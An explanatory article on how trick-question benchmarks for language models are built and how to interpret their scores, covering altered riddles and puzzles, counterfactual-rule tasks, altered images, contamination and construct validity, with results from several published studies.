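# Trick-question benchmarks for language models: how they are built and what their scores mean

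## What a trick-question benchmark is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In a trick-question benchmark, the most plausible-sounding answer to each question is wrong. Researchers use these questions to test whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, bases its answer on the situation in the question or repeats a pattern from similar text.

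*Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) asks large language models (LLMs) which weighs most: three pounds of air, two pounds of bricks, a pound of feathers or a pound of water. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, chose the bricks. Bricks are the *likely answer*, the one that would be right for most similar-sounding questions, because people nearly always write about bricks as heavier than air. The *decisive detail* is the fact that makes the likely answer wrong, here that the air weighs three pounds. The *answer key* lists the answers that the benchmark's creators count as correct, here the air. This question states its decisive detail, but others only imply it. The car wash question, for example, asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the reader has to notice that the car needs to get there too.

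An answer is *grounded* if it changes when the relevant facts in the question change. If the amount of air is cut to half a pound, a grounded answer changes to the bricks. *Pattern-matching* means answering based on the question's resemblance to familiar text, regardless of the facts it states. A model that does this picks the bricks both times, so it is right about the half pound of air only by luck. Strictly speaking, no single answer can show that a model's answers are grounded, because the definition depends on how the model would answer if the question were different.

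### Why a right answer to an ordinary question settles little

A language model starts as a large collection of numbers set at random. Developers feed it passages of text, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training then adjusts the numbers so that the word that did come next would get a higher probability another time. After "I wrote a", for example, a trained model should rate "letter" or "book" as probable and "waffle" as improbable (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*). To write a reply, the model picks a word using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Since the internet contains sums, summaries and exam questions with their solutions, a model can learn to do many tasks by getting better at continuing such pages.

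Developers now add reinforcement learning after next-token prediction. In this stage, the model produces answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that score well. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) credit recent advances in reasoning mainly to this combination in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Many models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

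A model asked which weighs more, a brick or a feather, can arrive at "the brick" in two ways. It can represent the two objects and compare them, or it can continue the sentence the way such sentences usually continue. The right answer does not show which method the model used. A trick question is meant to make the two methods produce different answers.

### The inference from a right answer

Written out, the argument that these tests rely on is short:

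1. The likely answer to this question is wrong.
2. A model that pattern-matches gives the likely answer.
3. This model gave a different answer, the one in the answer key.
4. So this model did not pattern-match.

The form is valid: if the first three lines are true, the fourth follows. Each of the three can be false, though.

Whether the likely answer is wrong depends on the answer key, which can contain mistakes or accept only one reading of an ambiguous sentence. Whether the model gave the keyed answer is close to a direct observation, but a lucky guess on a multiple-choice item or a lenient grader can make the score misleading. The most fragile assumption is that pattern-matching leads to the likely answer, which holds only while the trick is unfamiliar. Once a question and its solution circulate online, they can enter the training data, which researchers call *contamination*, and the surprising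 answer then becomes the familiar one. A model might also learn to recognize trick questions in general and avoid the obvious option whenever a question seems too easy.

A little probability shows how much this costs. The evidence that a right answer gives for grounding is the ratio

P(right answer | grounded) / P(right answer | pattern-matching).

In an invented example, a grounded model might answer an ordinary question correctly 95% of the time and a pattern-matching model 90%, a ratio of about 1.06, so the question barely distinguishes them. On a fresh trick question, the grounded model might still be right 95% of the time but the pattern-matching model only 5%, a ratio of 19. If contamination raises that 5% to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the question distinguishes the models little better than an ordinary one, even though its wording hasn't changed.

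Contamination is a *confound* here, meaning a factor other than the ability being tested that could produce the same score. The more confounds a test fails to rule out, the weaker its *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. A benchmark can be accurately scored, hard, and good at ranking models, yet have poor construct validity if it ranks them by their exposure to riddles.

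Most people who cite these tests want to go one step beyond line 4, from "did not pattern-match" to "understood the situation". That step assumes there is no third way of arriving at the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern-matching and reasoning but is nearer to pattern-matching. If he is right, the tests' division between pattern-matching and understanding is too crude. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replies, in effect, that people need to know the reason behind one answer to trust the next, especially in fields where nobody can check a result the way they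 would check a proof.

People also argue in the other direction, inferring a lack of understanding from a wrong answer. This inference is logically invalid. Pattern-matching would produce the likely answer, but so might haste or an arithmetic mistake.

### Where the method comes from

Psychologists used questions of this kind on people first. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the best-known examples, the three items of the Cognitive Reflection Test, as a measure of the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In one item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

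Frederick had evidence that 10 cents is the answer that comes to mind first. It was the most common wrong answer, and people who got the problem right had often crossed out 10 cents in the margin and written 5, never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. Frederick also asked a comparison question, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. People did much better on it, although the algebra is the same and the numbers are less convenient (the bagel costs 12 cents). Poor arithmetic alone would not explain this difference, because it would not make the problem with easier numbers harder.

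Of 3,428 respondents, most of them American undergraduates, 17% solved all three items and 33% solved none. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the highest-scoring site, just under half solved all three. Someone who writes "10 cents" still knows what a price is, so the same mistake by a model doesn't prove that it lacks the concept. After two decades in print, the bat-and-ball problem is useless in its original form for testing a language model, because "5 cents" is now the familiar answer.

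A related idea in computer science comes from *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), in which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a replacement for the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that the Turing test rewards evasion and deceit, and proposed asking the machine what a pronoun refers to instead. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big ..." The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

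That one-word switch makes a *matched pair*, two nearly identical questions that differ in the decisive detail and so have different right answers. The pairing was meant to block shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun that most often appears near "too", gets one question right and the other wrong. Levesque and colleagues saw that careless wording could still allow shortcuts. In "the women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", only the women can be pregnant, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. A sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because it was going so fast has a similar flaw, since racecars and speed are often mentioned together, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They also worried about items that people would find unclear, such as one in which Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner,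 where either man may have won.

The Winograd Schema Challenge became a contest. According to its web page, the best entry, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, got 58% of the questions right, and the organisers gave no prize. Language models passed that score long ago.

Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, illustrated the problem of shortcuts by asking whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has written about this, but a person can work out the answer from the animal's short legs and the height of the hedges. Levesque complained that AI research had grown content with a good semblance of intelligent behaviour, achieved by what he called "cheap tricks". Such tricks are hard to exclude, even with this question. A program that answers "no" whenever it finds no report of an event would be right about the crocodile, but it would also answer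 "no" about a gazelle, which could presumably clear the hedges.

### Evidence that likelihood pulls on answers

The inference holds only if language models favour likely answers even when likelihood has no bearing on the question. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (Autoregression means next-word prediction, and the embers are its traces in other tasks.) One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding is mechanical and has exactly one right result.

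In one experiment, GPT-4 had to decode three sets of enciphered sentences. The first set contained ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaced some of their words with improbable ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the third shuffled the words of the second ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The enciphered inputs were about equally improbable in all three sets, so only the probability of the correct output differed. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

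McCoy and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. The best output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

For a system that applies the cipher perfectly, the left-hand factor is zero for every sentence but the right one, so it doesn't matter how ordinary that sentence is. A model applies the cipher imperfectly, so several candidate sentences remain possible, and P(output) pushes the answer toward the most ordinary one. In a variant of the experiment that closely resembles a trick question, the researchers changed a single word so that the text decoded to "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 returned "own". On sentences altered like this, both models produced the ordinary version more often than the correct one.

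The rarity of the task also mattered. GPT-4 made acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that improbable cases are harder for these models, but not impossible. Most of their experiments simply stated the task, without asking the model to work step by step.

The same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later repeated part of this work, which had tested models from 2023, on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They reported large gains in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Accuracy on second-letter acronyms rose to 99.9%. Accuracy on the cipher also rose a great deal, but it ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable, a gap no narrower than GPT-4's. Where o1-preview scored near 100% on both the common and the rare form of a task, a harder version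 could bring the difference back. For example, it sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but did better at alphabetical order when every word on the list began with the same letter.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar split in GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024 without a reasoning mode. When the cipher shifted each letter by three places, the model decoded all the English texts but only 28% of the texts made of nonsense words. They attribute this to contamination, arguing that the model had memorised how common words look in a common cipher. A preference for probable output would also explain the result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

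For 2026 models, the nearest comparison is letter counting, which is similar to the counting tasks in the original set. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports 3,000 attempts by six models in each of two settings. The models were correct 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set high, and two Claude models made no errors in either setting. Scores near 100% leave almost no room for a gap between probable and improbable answers to appear. The errors have mostly gone from this task, but these scores can't be used to tell whether the models are still pulled toward probable answers.

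Williams and Huckle wrote 30 questions by hand, including the ones about bricks and air, in an early attempt to test models on more everyday questions than ciphers and letter counts. Larger sets such as SimpleBench came later. The questions drew on altered puzzles, spatial layouts, family relations, counting, wording and popular science. A question qualified if it seemed easy for an average adult and at least one of the chosen models failed it. Williams and Huckle marked each response from 0 to 100%, with deductions for faulty reasoning, so their averages are not simply shares of right answers. GPT-4 Turbo came first of seven models with 38%, while the 14 people who had taken the quiz averaged 86%. With so few questions, the margin of error is wide, from 23% to 55% for GPT-4 Turbo. The selection rule also lowered the models' scores, because it excluded any question that every model could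 answer. Because the design has no matched pairs, a model that had only learned to reject bricks as the answer would have earned the same mark for its answer as one that had read the weights.

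## Altered riddles and puzzles

A famous riddle has an answer that anyone can look up, so it can serve as one half of a matched pair. Researchers write the other half by changing a few words so that the famous answer no longer fits. The famous answer is then the likely mistake, and the changed words determine the correct answer.

### How researchers alter a puzzle

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, wrote 97 altered puzzles, which they call "unpuzzles". One of their examples starts with a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person to walk past opens every locker, the second closes every second one, and the third changes every third one, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. This continues until 100 people have walked past, and the question is how many lockers are then open. Each locker is changed once for every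 divisor of its number, so it ends up open only if that number has an odd number of divisors. Only square numbers do, so the ten lockers with square numbers are open.

Making an altered version takes five steps:

1. Choose a puzzle that is common on the internet, preferably one with a short answer such as a number.
2. Check that the models know it. If a model can't solve the original locker puzzle, its mistake on the altered one is no evidence of recall.
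3. Change as few words as possible so that the old answer fails. In the altered locker puzzle, only the first two people walk past.
4. Keep the form and length close to the original, so that the resemblance remains.
5. Work out the new answer and rule out other readings. Here the second person closes half the lockers, which leaves 50 open. Gemini still answered ten.

Malek and colleagues also told their puzzle writers to try each altered puzzle on large models and start again if the models solved it. As in Williams and Huckle's test, this rule lowers the scores, so they don't measure how often models would fail on unscreened altered puzzles.

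An alteration does not always make the puzzle easier. *Misguided Attention* (2024), a public collection by the GitHub user cpldcpu, contains dozens of prompts altered in different ways. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, so the usual moral dilemma disappears. In another, the task is to measure exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, which is impossible because the jugs can only measure multiples of 6 litres. In a version of the bat-and-ball problem, the speaker stole both items and asks what the ball cost him, and the correct answer is nothing.

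cpldcpu compares the models' mistakes to the Einstellung effect in psychology, where people keep using a routine they have learned after it has stopped being suitable. By January 2025 the notes to the collection already described steady improvement, especially since o1. Some of the prompts have no settled answer, as cpldcpu acknowledges for a variant of the unexpected hanging paradox, and all of them are free for anyone to download and train on. The collection is better as a source of ideas than as a measuring instrument.

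### Models and people on the same riddles

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave altered riddles to both models and people in *The Riddle Riddle*. Their introductory example is a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is three days after Friday. In the test itself, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night, then leaves on Sunday in the unaltered riddle and on Monday in the altered one.

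The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each, making 60 questions. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times, for 5,400 responses. The prompt called the questions "word problems" and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers, marked each response right or wrong and noted whether the explanation relied on a trick or took the question literally. A person independently marked 240 of the responses and mostly agreed with the judge. In a second experiment, 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

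The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that the question didn't need. These errors are examples of *over-activation*, which means applying a constraint, or suspecting a trick, where there is none.

People's and models' scores on the real riddles are hard to compare, because the researchers threw out answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept answers from models that had seen it in training. The altered riddles were presumably new to both, and people scored about 30 points higher than models on them.

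### Asking a model to finish the riddle

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave them the first 40% of each real riddle's words and asked them to continue it word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot, in which the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left mostly a stock ending, such as "How is that possible?", which a model could supply without knowing the riddle. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it followed the original wording and counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word.

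All nine models could finish the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that none of them could finish. The table below lists the models by the share of riddles they completed nearly word for word.

| Model | Riddles completed | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
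| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that had memorised more riddles tended to do better on the original versions. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that had memorised the fewest did best on the altered versions.

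The researchers found the same pattern in individual riddles. When a model's continuation of a riddle was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 1.43 times as high. But its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model with an even chance on an altered riddle, that would mean a drop from 50% to about 43%.

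The drop is modest, but it suggests that the remembered answer gets in the way, because remembering a riddle goes with higher scores on the original and lower scores on the altered version. If some riddles were just about easier subjects, or if a model were better at riddles in general, scores on both versions should rise together. The evidence is only a correlation, since nobody controlled which riddles the models had seen. The best-known riddles may also make the strangest altered versions, and anyone might suspect a catch in a strange question. For example, the altered echo riddle asks what speaks with a mouth, hears with ears, has a body and feels the wind, and the expected answer is "a person".

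A model that has memorised a riddle doesn't always repeat the original answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of original riddles, but Gemini answered 86.0% of the altered ones correctly and Claude 34.6%. A lack of exposure to the originals therefore doesn't explain Gemini's higher score.

### The answer key and the wording

Before the experiment, Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per question. While marking the responses, they found that some real riddles also have a sensible literal answer and some altered riddles also have a valid inventive one. For example, the official answer to why three girls sharing an umbrella stay dry is that it isn't raining, but the umbrella might also be big. They therefore scored every response twice, using a *strict* coding that accepts only the official answer and a *permissive*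 coding that also accepts listed alternatives that resolve the problem.

The percentages above come from the permissive coding, under which a model can repeat the famous trick and still get credit if its answer fits the new facts. In the altered cowboy riddle, for example, this coding accepts the explanation that the horse's name is Sunday and that the cowboy left on a Monday. Strict coding made the models' drop from real to altered riddles somewhat larger. It also lowered people's score on real riddles from 50.5% to 36.7%, but on altered riddles only from 80.5% to 77.4%. Under both codings, models did better on the real riddles and people did better on the altered ones.

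The wording of the questions may also have misled the models. Nine of the 30 altered riddles still end with some form of "How is this possible?" People don't normally ask how a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night can leave on Monday, so the question suggests that something needs explaining and encourages the reader to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that a model is behaving rationally if nearly every riddle-like text it has seen contained a trick. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular question needs one.

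That reply answers the objection as they state it, but it doesn't address the closing question, which is part of the content and not just the form. Still, people read the same words and mostly answered literally, so the question can't explain the whole difference between people and models, although it could explain some of the models' errors. Replacing it with a neutral question, such as which day the cowboy left, would show how many errors it causes.

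The human scores also rest on less data than the number of participants suggests. Each person was given six of the 60 questions, so the 573 usable answers average fewer than ten per question. That is enough to compare averages, but not to show which altered riddles confuse people. The main limitation of the model scores is that, according to the researchers, none of the responses came from a reasoning mode. A model that writes out its steps has a chance to account for changes to a riddle, such as the cowboy leaving on a different day.

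### Models that reason before they answer

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning in eleven earlier models, six of them proprietary, using 149 variations on 25 well-known puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variations, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored lowest of the proprietary models at 29.5%.

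The researchers classify the top three as "thinking" models and compare each with a "non-thinking" model from the same company. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. The gain was smaller for Google's models, at 10 points, and for Anthropic's, at 8. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. Each comparison is between two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Models with a reasoning mode still failed on two out of five variations in 2025.

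Some of those failures are doubtful because the answer key depends on odd wording. In one well-known puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. The altered version says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the answer key gives 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One model's output included the explanation that the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction". Many people would read it the same way, because the original wording looks like a typing error.

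Another variation reveals more about recall. A condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires in a fireplace, a room of trained shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The keyed answer is the first room, presumably because a fire in a fireplace is harmless. That answer is debatable, but the models' reasoning was clearly wrong. All three chose the lions, on the grounds that they would have died or nearly died of hunger. They had carried over that conclusion from the famous version, in which the lions haven't eaten for three years. Fascendini and colleagues use almost the same alteration but leave the first room empty, which removes the doubt about the correct answer.

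Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried to prevent recall by instructing five smaller open models not to use memorised solutions or make assumptions, to read the problem twice and to check the result. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but most of the errors remained. The researchers say the models do much worse than people, but they report no human scores on the puzzles.

### Separating recall from inability

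A model that gets an altered puzzle wrong may have repeated the famous solution, or it may be unable to solve even the easy version. Malek and colleagues separated these two causes with a third kind of question, the *context-shifted* unpuzzle. It keeps the logic of the altered puzzle but changes the story and vocabulary so that it no longer looks like the famous one.

Their example is a puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, because two of the counts would have to reach zero. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder after division by 3, so counts that start with different remainders always have different remainders. The remainders of 13, 15 and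 17 are 1, 0 and 2, so no two counts can be zero at the same time.

The altered version changes 13 to 15, so there are equally many purple and yellow chameleons. They can pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. The context-shifted version has 31 fans of Spurs, 31 of Arsenal and 49 of Chelsea, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can likewise pair off and all switch to Chelsea.

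A model that can't work out that equal groups pair off should fail the puzzle whether it is about chameleons or football fans, while a model that can work this out but repeats the famous "no" for chameleons should fail only the chameleon version. The difference between the two scores therefore estimates how much the resemblance to the famous puzzle lowers the score.

Malek and colleagues made context-shifted versions of 64 unpuzzles, and all nine models did better on them. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Removing the resemblance raised average accuracy across the nine models from about 52% to 62%. Almost 40% of the answers were still wrong, even though the questions were meant to be obvious, so the remaining errors must have another cause, whether real inability, unclear wording or grading mistakes.

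The ten points are uncertain because of how the researchers selected the questions. They kept an altered puzzle only if large models failed on it, and a context-shifted version only if the model that wrote it (o1 or a version of Gemini Flash) could also solve it. Both rules widen the gap. But a model might recognise the chameleon puzzle even when it is retold with football colours, which would narrow the gap. A cleaner test would rewrite every altered puzzle and keep all the rewrites that preserve the logic, whether or not a model solves them.

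The models' written solutions provide separate evidence. Across the 97 unpuzzles, human readers found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave essentially the original solution and got the answer wrong. In 6 of the 38, the final answer was right anyway. In the chameleon puzzle, for example, o1 answered "yes" after a long calculation with remainders. The calculation shows that an all-maroon ending isn't ruled out, but o1 never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

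### Altered images

Researchers have found similar errors in vision language models, which accept images as well as text. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, drew a version in which one line is much longer and asked models which was longer. The test covered ten well-known illusions, each with a lookalike that contains no illusion. Nine also had a simplified control image to check that a model could do the underlying task, such as comparing two lines.

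Of the eight models, the three strongest (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) treated most of the lookalikes as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion". To Ullman's surprise, they also described some of the control images as illusions. This weakens the case that resemblance to a particular famous image caused the errors, because the controls weren't supposed to resemble one. The models may have responded as if any question comparing two simple shapes were a trick. Ullman assumed that people would find the lookalikes obvious and did not test any people.

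Counting questions have clearer right answers than questions about illusions. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth leg to dogs, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other images. Five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were always right about the unaltered images. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version.

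The models might have failed on the altered images simply because they can't count legs in pictures. Their perfect score on the unaltered images doesn't rule this out, since they could have answered from memory. Vo and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. A simple classifier could recover the number of legs from the models' internal encoding of the image with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised the average score from 17.05% to 38.14%. But some of the images are hard for people too, who scored from about 45% to 96% under a time limit.

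Two studies from 2026 found the same kind of error in newer models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of original images but 15.1% of altered ones. Of its answers to the altered images, 84.5% followed prior knowledge. On the benchmark's industrial images, however, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

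*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses images designed to make counting easy. It contains 554 pairs, each with a normal image and a version altered in one visible feature, such as a rabbit with four ears instead of two. Most of the numbers are small. People got 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones right, although each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones.

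On altered images, 77% of the models' mistakes were the usual number for that animal or object. If the models were merely bad at counting, their mistakes should have been spread over different numbers. The models were more likely to give the usual number when a feature was missing than when one was added.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the resemblance, much as the context-shifted puzzles do. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a more general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference, which suggests the models were responding to the picture rather than the word. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised it by the same amount, to 53.8%, while people did equally well with and without the warning. These tests ran without a reasoning mode.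 Switching it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average, but the researchers did not try this with the study's two proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

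## Counterfactual physics and other changed rules

A researcher can also change a rule that applies everywhere, such as a law of motion or the order of the alphabet, rather than the facts of a single riddle. The resulting world is *counterfactual*, meaning contrary to fact. The changed rule determines the correct answer to each question, but a model that overlooks it is likely to give the answer that would be right in the real world. One changed rule can also produce any number of new questions whose answers anyone can calculate, so the test doesn't depend on a stock of famous puzzles.

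### A cart in a world where F = mv

Under Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), so a steady push makes a cart go faster and faster. Suppose that force equals mass times velocity instead (F = mv), in units where one newton moves one kilogram at one metre per second. Someone pushes a 2 kg cart with a force of 6 N. Its speed is

v = F / m = 6 / 2 = 3 m/s

from the moment the push begins until the moment it ends. Under Newton's law, and without friction, the same push gives the cart an acceleration of 3 m/s². Starting from rest, it reaches 12 m/s after 4 seconds.

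| Question about the cart | F = mv | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 1 second | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Speed after 4 seconds | 3 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Distance after 2 seconds | 6 m | 6 m |
| Distance after 4 seconds | 12 m | 24 m |
| Speed just after the push ends, at 4 seconds | 0 | 12 m/s |

The questions about speed after 1 second and distance after 2 seconds are useless as tests, because both laws give the same answer. On the others, a model that has gone back to standard physics will answer 12 m/s or 24 m, or say that the cart keeps rolling after the push ends. A model that answers 0.33 m/s has used the new rule but divided 2 by 6 instead of 6 by 2.

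Even with a well-chosen question, a model can reach the same answer in two ways. It could get 12 m/s by applying Newton's law or just by multiplying 6 by 2. Asking about 5 seconds instead distinguishes the two, because Newton's law then gives 15 m/s and the multiplication still gives 12.

*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) scores answers to counterfactual-physics questions out of 3. A response that tries to use the new law but makes a serious mistake gets 2 points, and one that mostly explains the outcome with real-world physics gets 1.

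### Checking that the model took in the rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave this design a general form. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output, which also depends on the world w:

output = f_w(x)

For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. In the *default* world, base 10, 25 + 37 is 62. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine, so 25 + 37 is 63. The last digit is 3 and 1 carries because 5 plus 7 is twelve, or one nine and three. The procedure is the same in both bases, so a model that has learned to add in general should do about equally well in both.

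A model could also fail because it ignored or misread the words "base 9". To test for this, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, an easier question whose answer differs between the original and changed rules. For addition, they asked for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9.

They tested four models from the first half of 2023 on 11 tasks. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when prompted to think step by step.

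| Task | Changed rule | Default | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places at the start | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing objects on a map | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
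| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess score under the changed rules is close to the 50% expected from guessing. In base 9, even if every failed check meant a wrong sum, misreading the rule would explain only about 10 points of a 60-point drop. For weaker models, the checks are weaker evidence against misreading. Claude got 47.5% of the base-9 checks right and 0.9% of the sums, so it may not have understood the rule.

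Passing the check is also limited evidence, because a model that can use the rule when the question involves little else may still stop applying it partway through a longer calculation.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. Models that did better under the default rules mostly did better under the changed ones too, which would be odd if the default scores came only from recitation. All these scores predate the first reasoning models, so they describe only older models.

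### Words in the premise that prime the answer

A right answer in a counterfactual world can also mislead. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave five early models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with ..." and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the correct ending, "cabbages", and to "fish".

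GPT-3 preferred "cabbages" in 71.3% of such items, but in only 2.5% when the text began "Because cats are carnivores" instead. A lexical cue, a word that primes an answer by association, would explain the difference more simply than GPT-3 having accepted the imaginary world. "Vegetarians" and "cabbages" often occur near each other, so the first word makes the second more probable whatever the sentence means.

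The control keeps the word "vegetarians" but changes the right answer. After the same opening about vegetarian cats, the text continues "In reality, families feed cats with ...", and the right ending is now "fish". A model that only follows the word "vegetarians" should still prefer "cabbages". GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell from 71.3% to 28.0%. GPT-2's fell only from 53.7% to 51.9%, so its apparent grasp of the counterfactual came mostly from that one word. On a smaller set of items from a psychology experiment, GPT-3's preference fell much less, from 68.8% to 56.2%.

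Li and colleagues then wrote about "pets" instead of cats, so that the models couldn't rely on knowledge about cats. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, so the better ending for "In fact, people feed the pets with" is "fish". After "Because the pets are vegetarians", the better ending is "cabbages". GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of the "if" cases and 32.2% of the "because" cases, a difference in the right direction. But it preferred "fish" in 73.8% of cases with no opening sentence, so the presence of "vegetarians" moved it toward "cabbages" even when the grammar called for "fish".

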